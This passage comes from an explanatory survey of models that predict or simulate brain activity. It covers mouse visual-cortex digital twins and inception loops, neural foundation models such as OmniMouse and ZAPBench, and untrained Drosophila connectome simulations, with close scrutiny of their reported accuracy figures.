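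Partners were the most similar to the sending neuron, followed by near misses and then by neurons the axon never approached. This held within V1, within the higher areas and in both directions between them. The readout stores a neuron's position separately from its barcode, so the team could distinguish where in the visual field a neuron responds from what it responds to. Axons ran further alongside the dendrites of neurons that matched on either measure. Once two neurons were close together, however, only a similar barcode made a synapse more likely.

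The main results held when the team replaced the twin's correlations with ones from the recordings, so they are not an artefact of the model. Missed synapses probably make the effect look smaller than it is, because some connected pairs are counted as controls. But the rule is only a statistical tendency, too weak for anyone to reconstruct the wiring from the barcodes. The correlation between two neurons' similarity and the size of their synapse was 0.032, so similarity explains about 0.1 per cent of the variation in size.

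The study also trained an artificial recurrent network to classify images, and similar units became more likely to connect. Cutting connections between similar units reduced the network's accuracy more than cutting random connections of the same strength. Like-to-like wiring may therefore help vision, but this experiment tested it only in an artificial network.

### Testing the model's predictions in the animal

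A model that predicts responses to ordinary clips well may still fail on images designed to exploit it. Walker and Sinz tested this in *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models* (2019). In an *inception loop*, researchers record neurons in a living animal, train a model on the recordings, use the model to design new stimuli, and record the same neurons' responses to them.

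On the first day, the researchers recorded more than 2,000 V1 neurons in each of five mice as the animals viewed about 5,000 photographs. They trained a network overnight and selected 150 neurons per mouse that responded reliably and that the network predicted reasonably well. For each neuron, a program started with a random image and repeatedly adjusted its pixels to increase the predicted response, until it found no further improvement. The mice viewed the finished images over the following days.

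Many of the designed images contained corners, checkerboards and curved strokes. In the textbook account, V1 neurons instead respond best to Gabor patterns, which are patches of parallel stripes that fade out towards the edges. In the mouse used for this comparison, 131 of 150 neurons responded more strongly to their designed image than to the best Gabor pattern. The difference was statistically significant for 93 neurons, and significant in the other direction for only 2. For 114 of the 150 neurons, the designed image also drew a stronger response than the best patches from 5,000 new photographs, though by a less consistent margin.

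Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) later used the same method in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* to find out which changes to an image a neuron tolerates. For each neuron, they designed 20 images that differed from one another as much as possible, but that the model predicted would each produce at least 85 per cent of the response to the neuron's best image. In 500 neurons from eight mice, the designed images produced an average of 75 per cent of that response. Random alterations of the best image were smaller than the designed ones, but produced only 55 per cent as much activity as the designed images. The neurons therefore tolerated the particular changes that the model predicted, rather than small changes in general.

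These images showed that, for many neurons, one part of the preferred image had to stay fixed, while the other part could be almost any piece of a particular texture. The researchers had not built this pattern into the model. Ding and colleagues suggest that such neurons help detect the boundaries of objects.

An inception loop can't be run on the MICrONS mouse, because its tissue no longer exists. Ding and colleagues instead built video-trained twins of three other mice and used them to design images. Those images produced 80 per cent of the best response, again close to the predicted 85. This is indirect but fairly good evidence that the MICrONS twin would also have passed. The team then used the MICrONS twin to compare 19 sending neurons with the neurons they connect to, and found that the receiving neurons tolerated more variation. The sample was small, however, and the receiving neurons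 differed only slightly from near misses.

Most inception loops are used to find images that excite a neuron. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* points out that experimenters have hardly tested whether images predicted to suppress a neuron do so. The paper's models did poorly at identifying the least effective images for neurons that stay near their resting activity most of the time, because recordings of these neurons contain little information about suppression.

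### How far the word "twin" applies

Wang and colleagues describe their model as progress towards a "functional digital twin of the mouse visual system". It imitates how a mouse's neurons respond to what it sees under the conditions of the recordings, in which head-fixed mice watched a screen without performing a task. The model also needs the animal's running speed and pupil measurements as inputs, so it cannot generate behaviour of its own. To predict responses to a new film, a user has to supply these values from a real mouse or make them up.

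The twin predicts nothing about inhibitory neurons because the recordings left them out. It also cannot recover the timing of single spikes because calcium imaging blurs it.

More fundamentally, the model's neurons do not affect one another. Each has its own readout from the shared core, and no readout sends anything to another neuron or back to the core. Deleting one neuron from the model would leave the predictions for all the others unchanged, whereas silencing a neuron in a living cortex removes its input to every cell it connects to. Experimenters therefore cannot use the silencing test for emulations on this model. Inception loops do not fill this gap, because they change only what the animal sees.

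The core cannot stand in for the missing circuit. Wang and colleagues built an alternative version with attention, the mechanism language models use to combine information from different parts of their input. With the full training data, it predicted responses about as well as the original, even though the two cores compute their features differently. We therefore cannot tell from accurate predictions alone which core, if either, resembles the cortex. The wiring study used the version with attention and treated it as a black box.

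The twin doesn't learn from experience either. Its weights stay fixed after training, however often it processes a film, whereas a living mouse's synapses keep changing. The recurrent part of the core retains some information about recent frames, but Wang and colleagues trained it on 2.33-second segments, so it had little opportunity to learn slower effects.

The model is a simulation, not an emulation, by the definitions in Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap. A simulation is enough for many experiments on vision. A laboratory can test thousands of images on the model and then show the animal only the most informative ones.

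### Much smaller models

A large network may not be necessary to predict the responses of V1 neurons. In *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons*, Du, Núñez-Ochoa and colleagues (2025) started with a network of four convolutional layers and removed parts of it as long as it stayed accurate. They recorded 29,608 V1 neurons in six mice, each shown about 32,000 to 53,000 photographs, and analysed the 14,504 neurons that responded reliably.

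They scored each model by the fraction of explainable variance explained, which is the share of a neuron's repeatable response that the model accounts for. The four-layer network scored 0.73, a two-layer version scored 0.71, and a classical model, which applies one linear filter followed by a simple nonlinear function, scored 0.31. Du and colleagues then cut the first layer to 16 filters and gave each neuron its own small second layer, with 32 filters on average. These "minimodels" also scored 0.71. For 166 neurons from two monkeys, minimodels with an average of seven second-layer filters scored 0.56, the same as the larger networks.

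These scores do not show that minimodels are more accurate than the digital twin. The two scores are on different scales, because explained variance is closer to the square of CC_norm than to CC_norm itself. Responses to still photographs are also easier to predict than responses to video, because the model does not have to account for time. Du and colleagues also left out unreliable neurons and used a newer calcium sensor. A minimodel of V1 would not replace the twin's predictions for higher visual areas or moving stimuli.

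The minimodels show that a network can predict V1 activity well without copying the stages of the visual system. In a mouse, signals pass through several types of cell in the retina and then through the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, before they reach V1. Two layers of filters can approximate the combined result, at least for photographs. Small models are also easier to analyse. Some neurons respond similarly to different samples of the same texture, and in the minimodels most of this tolerance arose at the last step, where the readout combines features from neighbouring parts of the image. The usual view is that such tolerance builds up gradually from layer to layer.

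Du and colleagues also found that fitting thousands of neurons together gave almost no advantage over fitting them one at a time. This seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues' finding that pooling mice helped. The data may explain the difference, since the minimodel study recorded each neuron's responses to tens of thousands of different pictures, while the shared core helped most when recordings were short. The minimodels still shared some information across neurons, because their 16 first-layer filters came from a network trained on many neurons, and filters from one mouse worked equally well in another. In both studies, the models became more accurate as the animals saw more training material.

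## Neural foundation models and the effect of more data

The shared core that Wang and colleagues trained on eight mice is a neural foundation model, a model trained on recordings pooled from many animals or sessions and then adapted to a new one with little data. Other groups have since pooled much more data. *OmniMouse* (Willeke, Turishcheva and colleagues, 2026) used 323 recording sessions from 73 mice to test whether models of the brain keep improving with more data and more parameters, as language models have.

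### Why recordings are hard to pool

Neural recordings lack the shared vocabulary that lets a language model apply what it learned from one book to the next. Each session samples a different set of neurons, and nothing in the data indicates which neuron in one mouse corresponds to which in another, or whether any does. The number of neurons, the noise, the sampling rate and the animal's task also vary across recordings.

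A model built for a fixed list of neurons cannot accept a recording from another animal. *NeuroPB* (2026), a paper on decoding movement from brain activity, reports that many decoders are accurate within the session they were fitted to but do poorly on new sessions, subjects or tasks.

### From spikes to tokens

Language models cut text into short pieces called tokens and represent each one by an embedding, a list of numbers learned in training. POYO, which Azabou and colleagues introduced in 2023, similarly turns each spike into a token that combines an embedding for the neuron that fired with the time it fired. The embedding starts out arbitrary, and training adjusts it to reflect how that neuron's spikes relate to what the model has to predict, so the model learns an identity for each neuron without anyone having to label it.

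The number of tokens depends on how many neurons were recorded and how often they fired. POYO therefore compresses them with cross-attention, which computes a weighted average of all the tokens for each of a fixed number of learned queries. This gives the later layers an input of the same size from every recording. The user supplies another query that specifies the session and a moment in time, and the model returns an output such as the speed of the animal's hand at that moment.

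POYO+ (2025) adapted this to calcium imaging, which does not show separate spikes, by including the size of the response in each token. Its training data covered about 100,000 neurons. OmniMouse uses a similar scheme. Each of its tokens covers a third of a second of one neuron's calcium trace, and a new token starts every sixth of a second. The model adds embeddings for the neuron, the session and the animal. Its other inputs are the video shown to the mouse, the mouse's running speed and measurements of its pupil.

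Willeke and colleagues trained OmniMouse by masking, hiding part of the data and making the model predict it. Each training example is two seconds long and includes 4,096 randomly chosen neurons. The model predicts the last second of activity for up to 3,072 of them. Its input is the neurons' earlier activity, the simultaneous activity of other neurons, the video, or a combination of these, depending on which of 119 masking patterns is used. One trained model can therefore do several tasks that used to need separate models.

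### Four kinds of prediction

Claims that a model "predicts brain activity" can refer to quite different tasks:

- *Stimulus encoding* predicts a neuron's response from what the animal sees. The digital twin of the mouse visual cortex does this.
- *Forecasting* predicts future activity from past activity.
- *Population prediction* fills in the activity of hidden neurons from other neurons recorded at the same moment.
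- *Behaviour decoding* predicts what the animal is doing from its neural activity.

A good score on one task is weak evidence of ability on the others. A forecast can be fairly accurate just because calcium signals change slowly. Population prediction can exploit fluctuations that many neurons share, for example when the animal becomes alert, even if the model has learned nothing about vision. Population prediction also works only for neurons that experimenters have recorded at some point, because the model needs a learned embedding for each neuron whose activity it predicts.

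### What OmniMouse gained from data and from size

Willeke and colleagues count 3.1 million neurons and more than 150 billion tokens, where a token is a single measurement of one neuron's activity. The neuron count includes repeats, because the same neuron can appear in several sessions, or more than once in one session if the imaging planes are closely spaced. This averages about 48,000 measurements per counted neuron, or very roughly one to two hours of recording. Thousands of neurons in a session respond to the same film at the same time, so their measurements overlap heavily in content. The dataset is very large for neuroscience, but 150 billion tokens of text would be far more varied.

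The team scored predictions of neural activity by single-trial correlation, which is the correlation between predicted and recorded activity with no correction for noise. These scores look much lower than the normalized correlations reported for the digital twin. In the invented example used earlier to explain CC_norm, 15 per cent of the variance in a single showing was repeatable, so even a perfect model of that neuron's response to the video would have a single-trial correlation of only 0.39.

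For comparison, the researchers trained specialised models and a small OmniMouse on the same eight sessions, each from a different mouse. They then trained OmniMouse models of several sizes on all 323 sessions. In the table, "5M" means about 5 million parameters in the main stack of layers, and higher scores are better.

| Task | Best specialised model, 8 sessions | OmniMouse 5M, 8 sessions | OmniMouse 5M, 323 sessions | OmniMouse 80M, 323 sessions | OmniMouse 300M, 323 sessions |
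|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Forecasting with video | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Population prediction | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Population prediction with video | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Behaviour decoding | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.76 |

With the same eight sessions, OmniMouse beat the specialised models on everything except running speed, which both POYO+ and an older method called CEBRA decoded better. The comparison for forecasting and population prediction without video is not quite fair, because the specialised model received no behavioural data. When forecasting, OmniMouse always received the mouse's running speed and pupil measurements for the full two seconds, including the second it had to predict.

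The other columns show the effects of data and model size separately. Training the 5M model on 40 times as many sessions improved it on every task. Making the model 16 times larger, from 5M to 80M, also helped, but mostly with decoding behaviour. Increasing its size further to 300M made almost no difference. Willeke and colleagues conclude that the amount of data now limits these models more than their size does.

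Two details weaken the case for pooling data across animals. First, the researchers tested every model on the same seven mice, and the larger training collections included more sessions from three of them. Some of the improvement may therefore come from having more data on those three mice. Second, the advantage of pretraining on hundreds of sessions disappeared when the researchers averaged the predictions of five models on data from Sensorium 2023, a public competition to predict mouse responses to video. The 80M model, frozen except for new embeddings fitted to the competition data, scored 0.313, while a 5M model trained from scratch on the competition's ten mice scored 0.295. Averaging five models of each kind raised both scores to 0.327, and averaging five small models trained only to predict responses from video and behaviour gave 0.332. All three averages beat the competition winner's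 0.291.

### Forecasting the brain of a fish

OmniMouse forecasts activity one second ahead in a small part of the mouse brain. *ZAPBench* (Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues, 2025) sets the harder test of forecasting about half a minute of activity across most of a larval zebrafish's brain. The larva is transparent, so a microscope can scan nearly its whole brain with a thin sheet of laser light.

The researchers recorded 71,721 neurons in one six-day-old fish for about two hours. They paralysed the fish and projected moving patterns beneath it, while electrodes on its tail picked up the nerve signals that would have made it swim. In some parts of the experiment these signals controlled the pattern, so the fish experienced something like swimming through water. The nine conditions included flashes, rotating stripes and darkness. Models were trained on 70 per cent of the data from eight conditions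 and tested on later data from the same conditions, while the ninth was used only for testing.

A model sees either 4 or 256 frames of past activity, about four seconds or four minutes, and predicts the next 32 frames. The score for each step *h* into the future is the mean absolute error, the average size of the gap between the predicted activity Â and the recorded activity A over all N neurons and all T starting times:

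MAE(h) = (1 / TN) · Σ |Â(t + h, n) − A(t + h, n)|

Two simple baselines help interpret the errors. One predicts that each neuron's activity will stay at its recent average. The other ignores recent activity and predicts the neuron's average response to whatever is on the screen.

The first baseline gives a rough idea of how long a neuron's recent activity helps predict its future activity. Up to about nine seconds ahead, the best guess was the neuron's average over the last four frames. Beyond that, its average over the last two minutes was better. Trained models also lose their advantage as they predict further ahead. At the end of the half minute, with only four seconds of context, just 53 of 120 model runs beat the baseline that used only the stimulus.

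The best method with short context was a network that uses the microscope's three-dimensional video instead of a separate trace for each neuron. *Forecasting Whole-Brain Neuronal Activity from Volumetric Video* (Immer, Lueckmann and colleagues, 2025) reports that the network's error one frame ahead was about 8 percentage points lower than that of the best trace-based model. Over the full half minute, its predictions had an average correlation of only 0.15 with the recorded activity, compared with 0.12 for the trace-based model. With four minutes of context, the correlations rose to 0.19 and 0.16, and the two methods had almost the same error after the first few frames.

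Long context may help simply because many of the stimuli repeated about once a minute, so a model that sees four minutes of activity can learn the schedule and continue it. The video model can't do this with short context, so Immer and colleagues tested what it uses instead. It forecast just as well from an artificial video in which each cell had uniform brightness. When they also shuffled which trace belonged to which cell, the error rose by about 2 per cent, so the relationships between neighbouring neurons improve the model's forecasts only slightly.

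Most trace-based models did not clearly improve when given the activity of other neurons, which is surprising because neurons drive one another. This may be partly because the recording captured only about one frame per second, while the fastest zebrafish neurons can fire around a hundred times in that time. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025) describes an automated search for better ZAPBench models. The best model from the initial search gave each neuron a learned embedding, as POYO does, and added a learned "global brain state" shared by all neurons. The researchers behind ZAPBench are also mapping the synapses of the same fish, which would let future models use the real connections.

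### When other subjects do not help

Immer and colleagues also tried the standard approach for foundation models, pretraining the video model on two or eight other zebrafish and then training it further on the ZAPBench fish. Neither version did better than a model trained on the ZAPBench fish alone. Adding about 14 per cent more data from that fish reduced the error by 1.5 per cent, a small improvement but more than pretraining on eight other fish gave. The researchers suspect that differences in signal and noise between animals kept the pretraining from helping. The pretraining also used a slightly different objective, because no one had outlined the individual neurons in the other fish.

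Ye and colleagues ran into a similar problem with NDT3, a model for decoding movement that they published in 2025. They pooled recordings from electrodes in the motor cortex of monkeys and people. According to Willeke and colleagues, the result shows that the variability of the data limits scaling, and that pretraining alone cannot fully overcome it. This matters for brain–computer interfaces, which let paralysed people control a device with their neural activity. A decoder for a new patient would be much easier to build if thousands of hours of recordings from other people could replace most of the patient's own training data.

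Mouse visual cortex may be a favourable case. Wang and colleagues' mice all watched similar films under nearly identical conditions, and the model's shared core meant that each new animal needed much less recording time. Motor recordings vary in task, electrode position and even species.

### Human brain responses

Recording thousands of single neurons requires opening the skull, so most large human datasets come from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). The scanner measures changes in blood oxygen level, which rises and falls over several seconds after neurons become active. Each measurement covers a voxel, a block of tissue typically two or three millimetres wide that can contain hundreds of thousands of neurons.

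TRIBE, which d'Ascoli and colleagues at Meta published in 2025, is a stimulus-encoding model. It combines embeddings of a film's video, sound and spoken words to predict fMRI responses across the brain. Willeke and colleagues regard it as the closest counterpart to OmniMouse outside single-cell research.

Even a perfect model of this kind would leave out most of what a brain emulation needs. If half the neurons in a voxel responded to vertical edges and half to horizontal ones, the voxel's signal would be nearly the same for both, although different neurons were active. The signal also does not show the order in which neurons fired or separate excitation from inhibition. Zanichelli and colleagues give fMRI little space in their survey because it cannot resolve single neurons or spikes. A model like TRIBE can still show which regions respond to speech or faces, and researchers can collect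 many hours of data from healthy volunteers.

### Data, noise or architecture

For language models, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) described the effect of scale with a formula of this form:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the model's error, N its number of parameters and D the amount of training data. A, B, α and β are constants fitted to experiments. E is the error that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because text is partly unpredictable. Once the N term is small, a larger model barely reduces the error, but more data still helps if the D term is large.

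OmniMouse fits this pattern, with a small N term and a larger D term. But Willeke and colleagues tested only five amounts of data, none between 64 and 323 sessions, which isn't enough to predict how far the improvement will go. They speculate that richer data could produce sudden new abilities, as some researchers have claimed for language models, but their results contain no evidence of this yet.

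The formula also wrongly treats all recordings as interchangeable. More text gives a language model more examples of words already in its vocabulary, whereas another mouse brings thousands of new neurons, each needing its own embedding. OmniMouse has about 779 million parameters for the identities of neurons, sessions and animals, several times as many as the rest of the 80M model, and most are trained on only an hour or two of recording. Longer recordings of the same neurons and more varied stimuli would probably help more than more sessions of the same kind. The fish results support this, as does POCO, a 2025 forecasting model that improved with longer recordings.

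Architecture matters too. In forecasting with video, switching from the specialised model to OmniMouse raised the score from 0.18 to 0.25 on the same eight sessions. Forty times more data then raised it by the same amount, to 0.32. Results also depend on the type of measurement. Antonello and colleagues (2023) found that performance did not level off with scale when they predicted fMRI responses to language and sound, perhaps because fMRI averages over many neurons, which removes much of the variation that makes single cells hard to predict.

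The role of noise is the least certain. More data still improves OmniMouse, so it has not reached the limit set by noise. On ZAPBench, a correlation of 0.19 could mean that the models are poor or that a fish's brain is hard to predict half a minute ahead. To find out, researchers would need to show one fish the same stimuli many more times, but the microscope's light damages living tissue, which limits how long they can record.

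## Running the fly connectome without training it

Modellers can run a wiring map as a simulation with almost no fitting. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) turned an early release of FlyWire into a network of 127,400 spiking neurons and adjusted only one parameter. Everything else came from the map, the predicted neurotransmitters or earlier studies of fly neurons. Other groups fit many more of the missing quantities, which makes it hard to tell how much of a model's success comes from the wiring.

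### One rule for every neuron

Every neuron in the model is a leaky integrate-and-fire unit that obeys the same two equations:

τ_m · dv/dt = g − (v − v_rest)

τ_s · dg/dt = −g

Here v is the neuron's voltage and g is its total synaptic input, also in millivolts, which takes the place of R · I(t) in the equation given earlier. The first equation pulls the voltage towards v_rest + g, and the second makes the input fade. When neuron j spikes, the input g of every neuron i that it connects to changes 1.8 milliseconds later by

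w_ij = s_j · n_ij · 0.275 mV

The number of synapses from neuron j to neuron i is n_ij. The sign s_j is −1 (inhibitory) if j's predicted transmitter is GABA or glutamate, and +1 (excitatory) for any other transmitter, including dopamine and serotonin.

A neuron rests at −52 mV and fires at −45 mV. Its voltage then returns to −52 mV, its input resets to zero, and new input has no effect on it for 2.2 milliseconds. The time constants are 20 milliseconds for the voltage (τ_m) and 5 milliseconds for the input (τ_s). These values are the same for every neuron. No neuron fires until the experimenter stimulates the network.

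Shiu and colleagues adjusted only one number, the 0.275 mV. They chose it so that sugar-sensing neurons firing 100 times a second would drive MN9, a motor neuron for feeding, at about 80 per cent of its maximum rate.

These values determine how many synapses must act together to make a resting neuron fire. The voltage has to rise by 7 mV, and dividing 7 by 0.275 suggests about 25 synapses. That would be right only if the input stayed constant, but it fades much faster than the voltage can respond. If N excitatory synapses act at the same moment, the solution of the two equations is

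v(t) − v_rest = N · 0.275 mV · [τ_s / (τ_m − τ_s)] · (e^(−t/τ_m) − e^(−t/τ_s))

This peaks after about 9 milliseconds, at 0.043 mV per synapse, so about 160 synapses must be active at once to reach the threshold. In the earlier three-neuron table, one spike from A would raise C's voltage by about 1.3 mV, and one spike from B would lower it by about 0.35 mV.

FlyWire's connections average no more than about 20 synapses, even when those with fewer than five are excluded. A neuron in the model therefore fires only when many of its input neurons spike within a few milliseconds, or when a few of them spike repeatedly. When the input neurons spike 100 times a second, about 50 synapses are enough to make it fire, because the effects of successive spikes add up.

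### From sugar to the proboscis

A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the tube it feeds through. Taste neurons at the tip send axons to the suboesophageal zone, a region at the bottom of the brain. Several layers of neurons there relay the signal to MN9, a motor neuron that lifts the rostrum, the largest segment of the proboscis. Shiu and colleagues chose this pathway because FlyWire contains all of it, whereas most other movements depend on the nerve cord, which FlyWire doesn't include.

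In the simulation, the sugar neurons on one side of the head fired at random moments, at a chosen average rate. At 10 spikes a second, 45 neurons in the brain responded, and at 200 spikes a second, 455 did, which is still less than half a per cent of the brain's neurons. The activity also stayed within a few hundred neurons in a version for a brain-inspired chip, described in *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (2025).

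MN9's response to sugar is weak evidence for the model, because Shiu and colleagues used that response to set the synaptic weight. The model's predictions of which neurons carry the signal are a better test. The researchers stimulated each of the 200 most active neurons in the model on its own, then silenced each one while stimulating the sugar neurons. Stimulating any one of 47 neurons was enough to activate MN9, and silencing any one of 14 of those 47 reduced MN9's response to sugar by at least a fifth.

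Earlier experiments had identified ten types of neuron that respond to sugar and make a fly extend its proboscis. All ten responded to sugar in the model, and eight drove MN9. The two that did not, Phantom and Usnea, may depend on mechanisms the model leaves out. Phantom inhibits a neuron that inhibits the feeding pathway. In a living fly, this may release the pathway from inhibition, but the model has no ongoing inhibition to remove. Usnea seems to rely on neuropeptides, signalling molecules that the model does not include.

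Shiu and colleagues also shuffled the connection weights. Stimulating the sugar neurons at 100 spikes a second activated MN9 in every run with the real weights, but in only 1 of 100 runs with shuffled weights.

Some of the model's predictions were new. Researchers had linked a group of taste neurons called Ir94e to an attraction to low salt. The model predicted that these neurons would suppress feeding on weak sugar but not on strong sugar. Shiu and colleagues tested this with optogenetics, a method that makes genetically modified neurons fire in response to light, and the flies behaved as predicted.

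The model also predicted how two groups of touch neurons in the antenna affect aBN1, a neuron that triggers antennal grooming. Only the first group activated aBN1 strongly in the model, although both would be expected to from the number of synapses they make onto it (103 and 78). The second group had a weaker effect because it also excites neurons that inhibit aBN1. Recordings from living flies confirmed the difference in aBN1's response, but nobody has yet tested whether this inhibition causes it.

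### What 91 and 95 per cent measure

Shiu and colleagues had experimental data for 164 of the model's predictions, and 91 per cent of them held. Most of the 164 came from one experiment. It used 106 types of neuron from the feeding region, and the researchers activated each type with light and watched whether the rostrum moved. The model's predictions for stimulation at 50 spikes a second compare with the results as follows:

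| | Rostrum extended | Rostrum did not extend |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted extension | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted no extension | 4 | 91 |

The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95 per cent. This is probably the source of a claim, reposted by the website Human Progress, that the model "predicted motor behavior at 95% accuracy". The figure covers only yes-or-no predictions about one movement. Because most of the neuron types have no effect on the rostrum, predicting "no extension" every time would have been right for 92 types, or 87 per cent. The stronger result is that 10 of the model's 11 positive predictions were correct, although it missed 4 of the 14 types that do move the rostrum.

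Excluding this experiment, 84 per cent of the predictions were correct. Most of these predictions are about whether a neuron responds, or whether activating or silencing it changes a behaviour. Shiu and colleagues do not expect the model's absolute firing rates to be accurate.

The results do not depend much on the exact synaptic weight. Accuracy across the 164 predictions was 85 per cent when the researchers lowered the weight by 30 per cent and 88 per cent when they raised it by 30 per cent, adjusting the sensory input to compensate each time. The results depend more on whether glutamate is treated as inhibitory or excitatory. When the researchers treated it as excitatory, bitter and Ir94e neurons no longer suppressed feeding, and the false positive rate in the rostrum experiment rose from 1 to 16 per cent.

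In *Specific, cumulative and reversible odour learning in a whole-brain connectome model*, Asis (2026) independently checked 13 of the model's published results on a newer release of FlyWire. Eight reproduced fully, three partly and two not at all. Asis had removed connections of fewer than five synapses, which the original model keeps, and had changed the sign of 44 neurons, so the two failures may be due to these changes rather than to the original model. Asis rechecked five results with the original settings, and four held.

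### Fifteen pathways through the brain and nerve cord

*Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026) applied the same equations and values to BANC, the map that joins a female fly's brain to her nerve cord. The network has 172,433 units and 35.7 million synapses. It includes every cell on BANC's connection list, even 6,404 labelled as glia or other non-neuronal tissue, which make very few of the synapses.

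Before attaching a body, the researchers stimulated 15 pathways whose role in behaviour is known. They wrote down three criteria for success beforehand: the target had to fire measurably more than without stimulation, the effect had to fall by more than half in a rewired control, and the response had to match a measure chosen to represent the animal's behaviour. To make the control, they shuffled which neurons received each connection but kept every neuron's number of connections and their signs.

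Seven pathways met all three criteria. Sugar activated MN9, and bitter suppressed that response, although the researchers had expected the suppression to fail because the shortest routes from bitter neurons to MN9 are mostly excitatory. Neurons that detect looming objects activated the giant fibre, the descending neuron for escape, in two of the tests. The other passes were DNg12, a descending neuron type for grooming, which activated the front legs, and two types of steering neuron, DNa02 and PFL3, which activated the legs more on one side. The remaining eight had various problems:

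| Pathway | Result |
|---|---|
| Giant fibre to the jump motor neuron | Worked only after the researchers added a gap junction |
| DNa01 (turning) | Worked only with background activity, and only from the left |
| DNp09 (walking forwards) | Worked only with background activity, and reduced leg activity instead of increasing it |
| Moonwalker neurons (walking backwards) | Activated leg neurons, but the model cannot represent backward steps |
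| Sugar neurons on the legs to MN9 | No response |
| LC4 alone (looming objects) to the giant fibre | No response at the planned stimulation, but a response when it was doubled |
| LC16 (retreat) | No response in the legs |
| LC10a (courtship) | The effect survived rewiring, so it was not specific to the measured wiring |

The share of a neuron's input that a pathway supplies explains many of these results. Pathways onto an identified neuron worked, at some level of stimulation, if they supplied at least about 2 per cent of its input synapses, while the seven that supplied 0.03 per cent or less did not. The sugar neurons on the legs, for example, supply only 0.02 per cent of MN9's input. Minnick and colleagues tested few pathways between these values, and changing the synaptic weight or the threshold would move the 2 per cent boundary.

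The giant fibre's connection to the jump motor neuron fails in the model because gap junctions are missing. BANC contains only 13 chemical synapses between the two cells, eight on one side of the body and five on the other. By the calculation above, eight synapses raise the voltage by about 0.35 mV, far short of the 7 mV needed for a spike. In a living fly, gap junctions also connect the cells. Minnick and colleagues represented these with extra synapses. With 104 on each side, the motor neuron followed some of the giant fibre's spikes, and with 208 it followed every one. The second result fits the calculation, which requires about 160 synapses for a single spike to get through.

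Even the sugar pathway was much weaker than in FlyWire. MN9 fired 1.9 times a second when the sugar neurons fired 200 times a second, and not at all when they fired 100 times a second or less. The synaptic weight of 0.275 mV is a likely reason. Shiu and colleagues set it using FlyWire's synapse counts, but BANC's software misses more synapses of some kinds, so the same weight may not suit both maps. For example, a neuron in the mushroom body has about 37 outgoing synaptic links in BANC, compared with about 200 in an earlier map.

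### Which part of navigation comes from the wiring

Minnick and colleagues then connected the network to NeuroMechFly, a physics simulation of a fly's body. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes an earlier demonstration that connected Shiu's brain model to the same simulated body, also through hand-chosen links.

Every 50 milliseconds, the program measures the odour on each side of the simulated head and converts it into firing rates for the smell neurons. A dark object looming above the fly activates visual neurons in a similar way. The network then runs for those 50 milliseconds before the program reads the activity of the leg motor neurons. Their activity sets only the size of each leg's steps, because NeuroMechFly's own controller produces the walking rhythm.

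To steer by smell, the program instead calculates the direction of the turn directly from the difference in odour between left and right. It then multiplies the turn by the *valence*, a number calculated from the network's mushroom body output neurons (MBONs). In living flies, some of these neurons promote approach and others avoidance. The valence is the number of spikes from approach neurons minus the number from avoidance neurons, divided by a constant. A positive valence turns the fly towards the odour, and a negative one turns it away.

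The researchers tested 20 simulated flies, which differed in their random input and starting conditions, in nine walled arenas with 32 odour sources in total. The flies reached an average of 30.25 sources, or 95 per cent. With rewired networks they reached 5.80, or 18 per cent. A random walk at the same speed reached 2.20.

These results seem to show that the measured wiring can navigate, but a second experiment, in an arena with three sources, gives a more limited answer. In some conditions, the researchers ignored the network's valence and fixed it at a chosen value:

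| Condition | Average sources reached, out of 3 |
|---|---|
| Measured wiring | 3.00 |
| Measured wiring, valence fixed at 0 | 0.00 |
| Rewired | 0.10 |
| Rewired, valence fixed at 1.44 | 2.55 |
| Mushroom body removed | 0.00 |
| Mushroom body removed, valence fixed at 1.44 | 3.00 |

A fly without a mushroom body still found every source when the program replaced the missing signal with a constant. The fixed rule therefore steers the fly, and the wiring supplies a valence high enough to switch that rule on. The wiring does contribute, because the signal passes through several layers of measured connections, and rewiring them reduced the valence from 1.41 to 0.11. But the rewired network failed mainly because too little activity reached its MBONs, a problem that commonly makes rewired controls misleading. Minnick and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment does not show that the connectome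 computes the turn.

They also tested whether the fly was just repeating a useful sequence of steps. They recorded each fly's leg commands, turned its starting direction by 30 degrees and replayed the commands without sensory input. The replays reached 2 per cent of the sources, compared with 94 per cent for flies that started from the same rotated position with their senses working. Navigation therefore depends on continuous feedback, but for smell, the part of this feedback that determines the direction of a turn bypasses the network.

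In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, a commentary on popular fly-brain demonstrations, Mineault (2026) argued that getting an intact connectome to run the full loop from sensation to movement was still a research problem. Minnick and colleagues have closed the loop, but only by using the odour rule and the body's walking controller.

### Steering the wrong way

With the steering rules switched off, only the leg motor neurons drive the body, so we can test how the wiring itself affects turning. In a living fly, the neuron DNa02 shortens the steps on its own side, so the fly turns towards that side. The model fly turned the other way. Stimulating the left DNa02 for two seconds with no smell input turned it 269 degrees to the right, and stimulating the right one turned it 219 degrees to the left.

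The reversal happens because the network has no ongoing activity. DNa02 normally shortens steps by reducing the activity of leg neurons. Without activity to reduce, it can only excite some of these neurons, which lengthens the steps on its own side. This makes two of the seven passes doubtful. Minnick and colleagues counted DNa02 and PFL3 as passes because leg activity was higher on the stimulated side, but in the simulated body this turns the fly away from that side.

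When every neuron received random input at two spikes a second, DNa02 reduced activity on its own side, but by slightly less than the planned threshold. In the body, a steady input to the smell neurons was enough to make DNa01 turn the fly the correct way from both sides, but DNa02 did so only from the right. Random background activity also weakened MN9's response to sugar until it no longer passed the test, so it is not a complete solution. A real fly's background activity presumably has a structure that uniform random input lacks.

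### Smell and learning

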